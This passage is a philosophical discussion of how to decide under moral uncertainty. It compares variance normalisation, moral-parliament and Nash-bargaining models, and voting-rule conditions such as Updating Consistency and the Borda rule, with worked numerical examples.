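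They therefore propose to equalise the *variance* of choiceworthiness, which is the average squared distance of the options from their mean. An absolutist theory might permit 50 out of 100 options and forbid the other 50, while a utilitarian theory might rank one option very high, one very low and the other 98 in the middle. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for the absolutist theory and about 0.07 for the utilitarian theory, a sevenfold difference that equalising the variance removes. MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments for their method, drawing on results by Owen Cotton-Barratt. One measures a theory's influence by how far its numbers are from those of a *uniform* theory, which ranks all options equally and so never affects a decision. The other adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that a single vote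 decides an election, and measures influence by how much a tiny increase in one's credence in a theory would improve one's decisions according to that theory. They report that, on either measure, only equalising variance gives theories equal influence.

### What neutrality requires

"Neutral" could just mean that one should not favour a theory without a reason. This requirement is hard to deny, but it doesn't entail equal influence. My Favourite Theory is neutral in this sense because it follows whichever theory has the highest credence, yet a theory with credence 0.49 has no influence if its rival has 0.51. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the one-person scale and the 10¹⁰⁰-person scale would not be favouring average or total utilitarianism either, although one of them would then govern nearly all her decisions about population. Refusing to rank any options on which the theories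 disagree would also be neutral, though there are good objections to all three policies.

A stronger argument is that equally credible theories should have equal influence because there is no relevant difference between them. If neither the evidence nor the stakes favour one theory, a method that gives it more influence makes the decision depend on something that isn't a reason. I think this is the best way to understand neutrality. It avoids Sepielli's objection about fairness because unequal influence would be a fault in the decision-maker's reasoning rather than a wrong done to a theory.

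Equal influence also needs a justification. If no fact makes the stakes greater on one theory than on another, no fact makes them equal either. A defender can answer that anyone who weighs the theories must put them on some scale, and that only equality treats similar cases alike. This answer works only if the theories can be equal in just one way.

### Equal by which measure

A similar problem affects the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when one has no reason to think any of them more likely. Suppose all anyone knows about a factory's cubes is that their sides are up to 2 cm long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under 1 cm is 1/2. If every volume up to 8 cm³ is equally likely, the chance is 1/8. The principle doesn't specify whether to apply it to length or to volume.

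Equal say has the same difficulty. Take two theories with credence 0.5 each and four options. On one theory, A is worth 10 and B, C and D are worth 0. On the other, A is worth 0 and the rest are worth 10.

| What one equalises | Options selected |
|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best (Lockhart) | All four tie |
| Variance | All four tie |
| Distance from worst to average | A |
| Distance from average to best | B, C and D tie |

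MacAskill and colleagues have a good reply to the last two methods. The theories are mirror images, so it is odd to give either more influence. But Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, appeals to equal say to support a different method, on which every theory distributes the same total of choiceworthiness among the options. If the total is fixed, Leicht argues, credence alone determines how many votes a theory has, just as it determines the number of delegates in a moral parliament. With the worst option set at 0, this method selects A and is essentially the alternative to the zero-one rule that Sen used to show that symmetry does not settle the matter.

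The formal arguments for variance rule out some alternatives, but they depend on further choices. The argument from the uniform theory uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Measuring distance by the largest single difference would make the same argument support Lockhart's method. MacAskill and colleagues could object to that measure because it ignores how many options a theory distinguishes. Adding up the differences without squaring them would take account of this, and it would not lead to variance either. The argument from voting power, which MacAskill and colleagues find more compelling, starts from "complete uncertainty" about how one's credence will be divided among possible theories, which is close to assuming a principle of indifference.

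Both arguments lead to variance normalization, which is some evidence for it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord claim in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* only that it "most plausibly" gives theories equal say. A collaborator on the search for a principled method was less satisfied with the results, and writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

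Variance also depends on how one counts the options. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. If one option turns out to be two options with no morally relevant difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and equalising them again reduces the second theory's influence. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged. Tarsney (2019) doubts that there is any natural way to assign these sizes without making the results implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation. He is criticising the Borda rule, but variance voting uses the same sizes.

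Variance voting also requires a decision about which options to include when measuring variance. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour counting only those available in the choice at hand, partly because nobody could estimate the variance over every conceivable option. If there are only two options and two theories disagree about them, equalising the theories' variance makes the gap between the options the same size on both. The theory with more credence then always wins, even if its credence is only 0.51, so variance voting agrees with My Favourite Theory in these cases.

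Lockhart's original principle also covers only the available options, and it gives the same result. Sophie has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism, so she would lie to the murderer under either method. Her case is an objection to equalising the best and worst of all conceivable options, not to the principle as Lockhart stated it.

Counting only the available options also brings back the problem with Lockhart's principle in the pair of choices above. Variance voting also selects A and D, even though both theories rank B and E together higher. We don't need to compare the theories to see that the decision-maker has done badly. So the reply that MacAskill and colleagues give to the charge of inconsistent comparisons, that they are only offering a way to decide and make no claim about how the theories really compare, doesn't help here.

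### When the stakes can be compared

The reason for giving moral theories equal say disappears if we can tell how much is at stake according to each one. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, already objected to treating theories equally when the stakes differ between them. MacAskill and colleagues accept this and argue at length that stakes are often comparable.

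Their simplest example compares two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare but disagree about whether animals count. Suppose 100 humans are worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 on the theory that counts them. If the theories are rescaled so that they give their best options the same value and their worst options the same value, the 100 humans are worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 20 on the other. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought. It is more natural to say that humans matter just as much as before and that there is more value in the world than she realised.

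Tarsney gives a similar account of Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. On the theory that values both, a unit of beauty is worth the same as a unit of pleasure. Since the theories agree about pleasure, she can use it as a common unit. Suppose she has credence 0.75 that only pleasure matters, and must choose between 10 units of pleasure and a combination of 6 units of pleasure and 20 of beauty. The combination has an expected value of 6 + 0.25 × 20 = 11, so she should choose it. Variance voting over the two options would select the 10 units of pleasure, because it gives the theories equal say and the pleasure-only theory has more credence, even though Clara knows that more is at stake on the other theory.

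Tarsney claims only that theories with enough in common can be compared, even if others cannot. For example, Clara might have no reason to think that pleasure matters equally on both theories if her belief in the pleasure-only theory depended on robust moral realism and her belief in the other depended on a much weaker view of what value is.

MacAskill and colleagues go further and argue that two theories can rank every option and every gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake. For example, someone who values her friends' welfare more than strangers' might come to value everyone's equally, either because she decides that her friends matter less than she had thought or because she decides that strangers matter more. More is at stake on the second view. If this is right, there are many versions of prioritarianism, differing only in scale, and a person can divide her credence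 among them. That would weaken MacAskill and colleagues' own case for equal say, because she could then maximise expected choiceworthiness even with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the pair that had seemed to show why equal say was needed.

MacAskill and colleagues also accept that comparable theories may have very unequal influence. Total utilitarianism counts everyone who might ever live, which they estimate at no fewer than tens of trillions of people in expectation. A rival theory counts only the roughly 7 billion who already exist. If present people matter equally on both theories, even a small credence in total utilitarianism will determine most decisions that affect the long-term future. They don't see this as an objection. A similar case arose before the first atomic test, when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody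 would have been justified in treating that outcome as less bad just to stop it from dominating the calculation.

The right choice can therefore depend on whether two theories are comparable. In Hedden's population case, if average and total utilitarianism agree about the value of a benefit in a one-person world, total utilitarianism prevails unless one is almost certain that it is false. If they have no common unit, variance voting over the same two options follows whichever theory has a credence above 0.5. Someone with credence 0.9 in average utilitarianism should then adopt the policy if the theories are comparable and reject it if they are not.

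Leicht hopes to avoid choosing between equal say and sensitivity to stakes. Under his method, most of a theory's fixed total can go to one option or be spread across several, so the gap between the best and worst options can vary. But the size of that gap depends on how values are distributed within each theory. In the example with four options, A wins because one theory's whole total goes to A while the other's, which is the same size, is divided among B, C and D, but this doesn't imply that more is at stake on the first theory.

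Equal say is most useful for someone like Beth, another character in MacAskill and colleagues. She is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but is certain that if both do, no amount of one can be compared with any amount of the other. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a mistake to tell her that the pleasure-only and accomplishment-only theories share a common scale. She could still use variance voting to choose between them, but she would be trading pleasure against accomplishment at a rate that depends on the available options and that she believes has no basis in the value of either.

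## Compromise and bargaining between theories

MacAskill and colleagues describe both elections and moral uncertainty as a search for the "best compromise", but the rules they recommend only add up scores. Other philosophers imagine moral theories negotiating, each making concessions in return for something it ranks higher. Since theories have no interests, these models need a different justification from the one for compromises among people.

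### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea of a moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Ord. In the version that Newberry and Ord defend, a theory with credence 0.4 has 40 of 100 delegates. Before a vote, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each then casts one vote. Under *proportional chances voting*, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with 30 votes wins with probability 0.3.

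The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate, because a small minority might otherwise win with an option that the majority hates. But if negotiations fail, the lottery could select exactly that option. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a lottery, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice that no lottery takes place, but the delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they don't notice.

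Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has credence 0.4 in a utilitarian theory that counts only human welfare, on which the pie is best. She has credence 0.3 in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 0.1 in one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 0.2 goes to a theory that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 0.5 chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. Without a deal, at most 30% of delegates would vote for the curry, so this prediction depends on an informal judgement about how they would bargain.

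Newberry and Ord call the analogy "more than skin-deep" because real parliaments also reconcile deep differences in values. But most of their case rests on the model's verdicts. The model doesn't depend on how one counts theories or require comparing stakes between them, and it finds compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness misses. The lottery trick also suggests that they don't take the delegates very literally. Misleading elected representatives about how their votes count would wrong them and their constituents, but nobody objects if Kira misleads imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord also admit that political theorists don't agree on what the best parliament is, so the analogy doesn't supply a ready-made rule.

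### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and make the bargaining precise. Each theory is a player with a utility function, which must rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, so the approach doesn't cover merely ordinal theories. The model also needs a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the players fail to agree. Let u₁(A) be the value of option A on the first theory, d₁ the value of the disagreement point on that theory, and p₁ the credence in it. For two theories, the *asymmetric Nash bargaining solution* is the option that maximises

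(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂

among the options that are at least as good as the disagreement point on both theories.

The mathematician John Nash derived the symmetric version, which has no exponents, in 1950 from four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) list in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Neither rescaling a player's utilities nor removing an option that would not have won may change the result. Players in identical positions must do equally well, and no available alternative may be better for one player and at least as good for the rest. The exponents in the asymmetric version give more weight to theories with higher credence.

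The product favours options that do fairly well on every theory. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 on one theory and 0, 0.7 and 1 on another, and that the disagreement point is worth 0 on both. The middle option wins whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying one theory's numbers by a million multiplies every product by the same factor, so the method needs no common unit.

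When a union and an employer negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think there is no such fact for moral theories. They say that the talk of bargaining is "only metaphorical", and that one should choose whichever disagreement point, or outcome if no agreement is reached, makes the method give satisfactory answers. Their candidates include the worst available result on each theory, a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a chance equal to the credence in that theory, and doing nothing. They therefore treat bargaining as a source of rules to test, and the rules have to be justified on grounds other than the analogy.

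One of their tests concerns Jenny, who has credence 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in a common-sense theory. She must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. In the table, the utilitarian value comes first and the common-sense value second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
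| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, then under the bargaining method she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she makes the two choices separately, she should toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average on both theories. Lockhart's principle and variance voting also give bad results when someone makes related choices one at a time. Bundling choices helps, but nobody can plan a whole life at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any smaller bundle would be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. On this view, Jenny should bundle the two choices because she can decide on both now.

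Another difficulty arises if the decision-maker has some credence in a theory on which all options are equally good. That theory's factor is zero for every option, so every product is zero and the method can't rank the options. When people bargain, someone with nothing at stake could leave the others to negotiate. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, says this problem suggests a "pertinent difference" between bargaining and moral uncertainty.

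In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Their 2024 paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the comparison open.

### Dividing resources by credence

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, is more enthusiastic about internal bargaining. He also calls it a metaphor, but he gives each theory a share of the person's money and time to bargain with, in proportion to her credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues turn this into what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. They start with Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences, a response they call *Proportionality*. They also point out that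 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, appears to do something similar by dividing its grants among "worldviews".

Dividing money among theories in proportion to one's credence in them can be wasteful. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which says it is wrong to create people and favours a contraception charity. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the value of her donations as 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. If she splits her money equally between fertility and contraception, the effects cancel out and the value is 0 on both theories. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, which has a value of 3 on both.

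In their model, the disagreement point is the outcome in which each theory spends its own share. The proportional split is therefore the default, and a deal can replace it only if the deal is no worse according to either theory. Where the choice is all or nothing, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of money. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. The tickets would give her a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they also offer a version in which she takes the option most likely to win the lottery, which here is the one My Favourite Theory recommends.

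Kaczmarek and colleagues say that theories are "modelled as" economic agents, so their market is a modelling device too. They defend it by appealing to its verdicts and to a preference for "optimal compromises" over "optimal gambles". But their model depends more on the market than Newberry and Ord's does on the parliament, because the market supplies the default. They describe each theory's representative as having "her fair share of property rights" over the decision-maker's resources. In an actual market, the default has authority because people own what they bring to it. The theories own none of Jane's fortune, so her credences would have to justify their shares in some other way.

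### What a concession to a false theory is worth

Compromise between incompatible moral theories differs from compromise between two people, because at most one of the theories is true, whereas both people exist and each keeps what the other concedes. If the theory that favours deworming is true, the money Jane gives to soup kitchens has only the value that theory assigns to it, which may be very little. Taking turns doesn't help either, because a false theory is still false when its turn comes, while two friends who alternate between restaurants each eat where they like half the time.

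Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor who has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. On each theory, the value of a donation is linear in money, and a dollar to the favoured charity is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other.

Suppose first that two donors, Ann and Ben, have contributed $60 and $40. Ann favours global health and Ben favours future generations. If each directs their own money, health gets $60 and future generations get $40. Sending the whole $100 to health would please Ann, but it would take $40 from Ben and give him nothing in return. The split depends on who owns the money, so nobody needs to compare how much Ann and Ben care about their causes.

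Now suppose one donor has the $100 and the same two credences. To treat her choice as a bet on the truth, we need a unit of value common to both theories. Assume that on each theory, a dollar is worth 5 units if it goes to the charity that theory favours and 1 unit if it goes to the other.

| Donation | Health theory true (0.6) | Future theory true (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to health | 500 | 100 | 340 |
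| $60 to health, $40 to future | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| $100 to future | 100 | 500 | 260 |

Moving a dollar from future generations to health gains 4 units with probability 0.6 and loses 4 with probability 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.8. This is the same for every dollar, so giving everything to health maximizes the expected gain.

The common unit affects which charity gets the money. If everything mattered twice as much on the future theory, the donor should give all $100 to future generations. If it mattered exactly 1.5 times as much, every division would be equally good, including 60/40. But no choice of unit makes 60/40 better than every other division. If the theories have no common unit, the donor can't calculate an expected value, but this doesn't by itself favour splitting. If the donor gave the theories equal say by equalising their variance, everything would still go to health, because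 the donor has more credence in the health theory.

The case of malaria nets is more favourable to bargaining. The nets produce a better outcome than the wasteful split whichever of Jane's theories is true, and she can see this without imagining a negotiation. But this shows only that the nets are better than the split. Giving everything to contraception is worth −10 on total utilitarianism and 10 on anti-natalism. If Jane could compare the theories and found that everything mattered ten times as much on anti-natalism, contraception would have an expected value of 45 and the nets only 16.5. Kaczmarek and colleagues would still recommend the nets, because on their view neither theory has a claim to more than half the money without the other's consent.

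### Whether the replies require parties

Defenders of bargaining could reply that people find proportional splitting intuitive, that it prevents one theory from dominating, or that it guards against large moral errors. Each reply might support treating theories as parties to a bargain, or it might support only risk aversion.

The mathematics makes the second reading possible. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

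p₁ × log(u₁(A) − d₁) + p₂ × log(u₂(A) − d₂).

As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, this is an expected value that uses the logarithm of the gain on each theory instead of the gain itself. Doubling a small gain therefore counts for as much as doubling a large one. A person with this attitude to risk would make exactly the same choices without any bargaining between theories. If gains are measured from the worst available result on each theory, the best division for Lloyd's donor is 60/40.

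Greaves notes that people are just as drawn to splitting when their uncertainty is about facts. Someone who accepts a single moral theory but doesn't know which of two charities works better may also want to give to both. That case involves no rival theories, so the intuition is weak evidence that theories are like parties to a bargain. Diminishing returns may explain some of the intuition's appeal, since maximising expected choiceworthiness can also recommend a split if the first dollars do more good than later ones.

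Lloyd accepts that splitting can be a bias. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, and similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often do the reverse. He replies that his intuitions about the donor survive reflection much better than his intuitions about splitting under factual uncertainty. That is some evidence, but it doesn't explain why the proportions should match the credences. Risk aversion alone doesn't require them to match. If the donor maximised the expected square root of her gains instead of their logarithm, she would give health about 69% of the money.

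Nash bargaining doesn't always give proportional shares either. Lloyd considers a risk-averse health theory, on which giving a fraction x of the money to health has value √x, while the future theory remains linear. If the disagreement point is the lottery, the Nash solution gives health about 50% of the money instead of 60%. It makes sense for a cautious person to accept less to avoid a gamble, but it is hard to see why global health should get less money because the theory that favours it is more risk-averse. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this result by making the proportional split itself the disagreement point, which brings back the question of why the theories are entitled to those shares.

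Plant complains that maximising expected choiceworthiness lets one small part of a person "bully" the rest. In his example, a donor could save a child's life through a malaria charity, but she has a tiny credence in a religion on which another charity saves people from eternal damnation. If the stakes on the religious theory are high enough, it determines her choice. The moral marketplace protects against this by giving the religious theory control of only a tiny share of her money.

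A theory can't be wronged, so the complaint must be that a person should not stake everything on something she thinks is almost certainly false. This may well be right, but it is a view about small probabilities of enormous stakes, and it applies equally to doubts about facts. A person can hold it without giving theories shares of the decision, for instance by limiting how much the stakes under any one theory can count. Newberry and Ord warn that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. The moral parliament is intransitive, since it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

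Bargaining doesn't always prevent domination, either. Suppose a theory with credence 0.99 values option A at 1 and option B at 0, while a theory with credence 0.01 reverses these values. If the disagreement point, the outcome when bargaining fails, is worth −1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the Nash solution is B. An imaginary breakdown in bargaining is no reason to follow a theory that is 99% likely to be false, even though a real negotiator who would be ruined by a breakdown has to accept poor terms.

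Plant also welcomes the marketplace as protection against very demanding theories. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large proportion of their resources, and 0.9 in a common-sense view on which this is admirable but optional. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to require large donations, because they are certainly permissible and failing to make them might be seriously wrong. Plant expects internal bargaining to lead the person to give roughly 10% of her money, or perhaps a bit more. Kaczmarek and colleagues think it appropriate to give away either everything or only the proportional share, because the common-sense view is indifferent between donating the rest and spending it on a car. But if that view is indifferent, its share can't be protected for its sake. The protection benefits the person who wants the car,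 so a defence of her freedom to buy it should appeal to her interests.

Newberry and Ord imagine two options, each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. They think an option that is moderately good on both theories would be better. Suppose the first two are worth 10 on one theory and 0 on the other, and the compromise is worth 4 on both. With equal credence in the theories and a common unit, the extreme options each have an expected value of 5 and the compromise has 4. Changing the credences or the unit never makes the compromise best, because at least one of the extremes always does better. But someone who maximised the expected square root of choiceworthiness would choose the compromise, which scores 2 against about 1.58 for each extreme, so risk aversion is enough to explain that choice.

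Nash bargaining captures this concern poorly because, with linear theories, it ranks the donor's 60/40 split equally with a lottery that has a 60% chance of sending everything to health and a 40% chance of sending everything to future generations. Assuming one of the two theories is true, the split guarantees that at least $40 goes to the charity that theory favours. The lottery has a 0.48 probability of sending the whole $100 to the other charity, compared with 0.4 if she gave everything to health. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with a weighted coin, although Lloyd is not sure he finds the lottery implausible.

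Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a further example, in which the formula ranks one of two equally risky acts above the other. Two theories each have credence 0.5 and measure value in the same unit. One act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. The other act has the same values if a fair coin lands heads, and those values are swapped if it lands tails. Both acts therefore give the agent an equal chance of 1 or 2. With the disagreement point at 0, the Nash product is about 1.41 for the first act and 1.5 for the second, because the second has the same average value on both theories. Two people might have good reason to prefer the second act because it gives them equal prospects, but someone who only wants to avoid a bad result has no reason to prefer either.

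Bargaining theory can help a risk-averse person whose theories have no common unit. If she uses logarithms, multiplying one theory's numbers by a constant can't change her decision, as it could if she used square roots. She still has to decide where to start measuring gains. If Lloyd's donor measures them from the worst available result under each theory, she gives 60% to health, and if she measures them from giving nothing to either charity, she gives 65%. Ann and Ben could settle this by asking what would happen to their money if they failed to agree, but a donor acting alone has no negotiations that could fail.

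## Which conditions on voting rules still have a reason behind them

A defender of the Borda rule can concede that moral theories have no interests, no claim to fairness and no property rights. The comparison with voters would then be only a source of candidate rules, and a rule would be justified by meeting conditions that make sense for moral uncertainty itself. MacAskill and colleagues mostly argue this way after introducing the analogy. They defend the Borda rule by its verdicts in cases such as Julia's and then by general conditions, which they trust more because nobody can tell whether a handful of cases is representative.

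But the conditions also come from the theory of elections, and some may seem obvious only because they protect voters. The reply works only if each condition has a reason that would persuade someone who has never thought of theories as voters.

### Anonymity, dictatorship and strategic voting

Ordinary anonymity can't hold for Julia's theories, because she has more credence in some than in others. One way to restore it is to imagine a hundred equal voters, of whom 35 share the utilitarian ranking, 34 the common-sense ranking and 31 the deontological one. Anonymity then means that only the total credence behind each ranking matters. This rules out My Favourite Theory, which reversed its advice to Sophie when her utilitarianism turned out to have two versions. MacAskill and colleagues give a reason for the condition that doesn't rely on equality among voters. They hold that if all the theories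 are merely ordinal, an option's appropriateness should depend only on how highly each theory ranks it and how much credence the person has in each theory. Someone with only this information has no other basis for a distinction.

Most of the reason for requiring non-dictatorship disappears when the voters are moral theories. Under the Borda rule with n options, a theory with credence above (n − 1)/n settles the whole ranking, whatever the other theories imply. That threshold is two-thirds for three options and three-quarters for four. It follows because the theory puts one option at least one place above another, and its rivals can put the second at most n − 1 places above the first. A citizen with that much power would be a dictator. But if Julia were 99% sure of a merely ordinal theory, she would have no obvious reason to limit its control over her decisions, and if she were certain of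 it, any sensible rule would have to follow it. The objection to My Favourite Theory in her actual case was that it wastes information, but that doesn't apply when the other theories provide almost none.

Resistance to strategic voting no longer matters when the voters are moral theories. Condorcet extensions are popular partly because a voter can seldom get a better result by lying about her ranking. The Borda rule is easier to exploit, as in the example of the friends choosing a restaurant. MacAskill and colleagues give this consideration no weight, since a theory can't misreport its ranking and the decision-maker knows what each theory implies. So one of the main drawbacks of the Borda rule in elections doesn't apply here.

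### Agreement among all the theories

There is a new reason to keep Pareto, the condition that a unanimous ranking should prevail. MacAskill and colleagues say that if every theory a person takes seriously forbids one option and permits another, there is an important objection to the forbidden option, even if the true theory requires it. The person is certain that the other option is better, so choosing the forbidden one would go against her own beliefs. This reason doesn't depend on benefiting the theories or respecting their decision.

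The Pareto condition is better justified for moral theories than for people trying to find the truth, such as doctors, who can all agree and still be wrong. If Julia's three theories take up all her credence, she is certain of anything they agree on. If she reserves 0.05 for theories she hasn't thought of, she is at least 95% confident of it, and Pareto becomes a strong presumption instead of a strict requirement.

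### Updating Consistency and the military commander

Some conditions on voting rules concern what happens when the set of voters changes. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) explains that the two main objections to Condorcet's principle involve such conditions. One is the *no-show paradox*, in which a voter would have got a better result by not voting. The other involves the twin condition, which says that adding a like-minded voter should not make the result worse for her own side. In an election, violations of these conditions look unfair and discourage people from voting.

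Updating Consistency, the counterpart for moral uncertainty, requires that increasing one's credence in a theory not make the ranking of options worse according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues note that elections seldom have to deal with an electorate that varies in size, whereas a thoughtful person's credences change often. The condition therefore matters more for moral uncertainty than for most elections.

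The example in the book is about Jane, a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She could do any of the following:

- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction, which kills 10 enemy civilians but saves all 100 soldiers on each side.
- B: bomb an ammunition factory, which kills 10 engineers and leaves 90 soldiers alive on each side.
- C: go in moderately armed, in which case 75 soldiers survive on each side.
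- D: go in heavily armed, in which case 95 of her soldiers survive and no enemy soldiers do.

She divides her credence among five theories. At first their weights add up to 16, and the fifth theory has a weight of 1, so its credence is 1/16. New arguments raise its weight to 5 and the total to 20, and her credences in the other four theories fall in proportion.

| Theory | Ranking, best first | Weight before | Weight after |
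|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

There is no Condorcet winner before or after the change. MacAskill and colleagues apply the *Simpson–Kramer method*, a simple Condorcet extension that selects the option whose biggest pairwise defeat is smallest. The next table shows each option's biggest defeat, which is the weight against it minus the weight for it, and its Borda total. An option gets 3 Borda points for each unit of weight on theories that rank it first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. These points put the options in the same order as the scores in Julia's case would.

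| Option | Biggest defeat before | Biggest defeat after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (by D) | 10 (by D) | 27 | 27 |
| B | 6 (by A) | 2 (by A and by D) | 26 | 30 |
| C | 8 (by B) | 4 (by B) | 19 | 31 |
| D | 4 (by C) | 8 (by C) | 24 | 32 |

The Simpson–Kramer method selects D before the change and B afterwards, although the fifth theory ranks D above B. (The book's footnotes give the size of C's later defeat as 5 and name B as the option that defeats D, but the winner is the same.) The Borda rule moves from A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. The book puts B ahead of C in the later Borda ranking because its calculation mistakenly gives the fifth theory a weight of 4. With the correct weight, C comes second, a result the fifth theory favours even more.

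The Simpson–Kramer method goes wrong because it scores each option only by its worst contest. D's worst contest is against C, and B's is against A. The fifth theory ranks C above D and B above A, so more credence in that theory makes D's defeat bigger and B's smaller. The contest between D and B hardly affects the result, even though the change turns B's lead of 9 to 7 into a lead of 11 to 9 for D, making D more likely to be the better of the two. If Jane's credence in the fifth theory rises gradually, the method selects D, the theory's second-best option, until her credence reaches about 12%, then B, its third-best, until it reaches about 29%, and then C, its best.

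This looks like a failure to respond sensibly to evidence, and a variation on the case makes it clearer. Suppose Jane begins with the later credences and has a 20% chance of hearing a proof of the fifth theory. If she doesn't hear one, her credences will fall back to the earlier set. (The numbers fit, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 1/4.) If she hears the proof, she will know that D is better than B. If she doesn't, the Simpson–Kramer method will rank D above B. She can therefore be sure she will prefer D to B either way, yet the method currently ranks B above D.

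Updating Consistency holds for the ordinary theory of risk, which has nothing to do with elections. If D has a higher expected value than B on each of two sets of credences, it also has a higher expected value on any average of the two, so maximising expected choiceworthiness never violates the condition. A similar reason can be given for the other main objection to Condorcet's principle, which is that no Condorcet extension satisfies *reinforcement*, as H. P. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978. Reinforcement requires that if two electorates choose the same winner, the combined electorate should choose it too. For one person, this means that if she would choose the same option however the evidence turned out, she should choose it before seeing the evidence.

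The case against Condorcet methods is less decisive if a rule may leave several options open. In 2019, Tarsney proposed a Condorcet method that excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and every option it beats. In Jane's case, this method permits A, B and D before the new evidence and A, C and D afterwards. It replaces B, the fifth theory's third choice, with C, that theory's first choice, which is a sensible response to the evidence. Tarsney claims only that his method mostly avoids the objection, and it leaves Jane with three of her four options. Either way, the dispute is about how a rule should respond to evidence, and neither side needs to appeal to voters' rights.

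### From the conditions to the Borda rule

The Borda rule and My Favourite Theory both satisfy Updating Consistency, so the condition doesn't decide between them. Under My Favourite Theory, if Jane's credence in a theory rises, either her favourite stays the same or that theory becomes her favourite. My Favourite Theory also satisfies Pareto, and its ranking of any two options never depends on a third. If theories were voters, the decisive objection to it would be that it is a dictatorship. Without that objection, critics have to argue that it ignores the other theories and that its results depend on how one counts theories. In reply to the point about counting, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014 that two theories should count as one if a person is certain that she will never face a choice in which they differ on what she should do.

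MacAskill and colleagues report that, among commonly discussed voting systems, only *scoring rules* satisfy the counterpart of Updating Consistency. A scoring rule awards points for each position in a ranking and selects the option with the highest weighted total. My Favourite Option is a scoring rule that gives points only for first place. MacAskill and colleagues exclude it by requiring each position to earn more points than the one below. Many rules remain, but nearly all of them recommend a retrial in Julia's case. A rule does so if second place is worth at least about 1.5% as much as first place, when last place is worth nothing.

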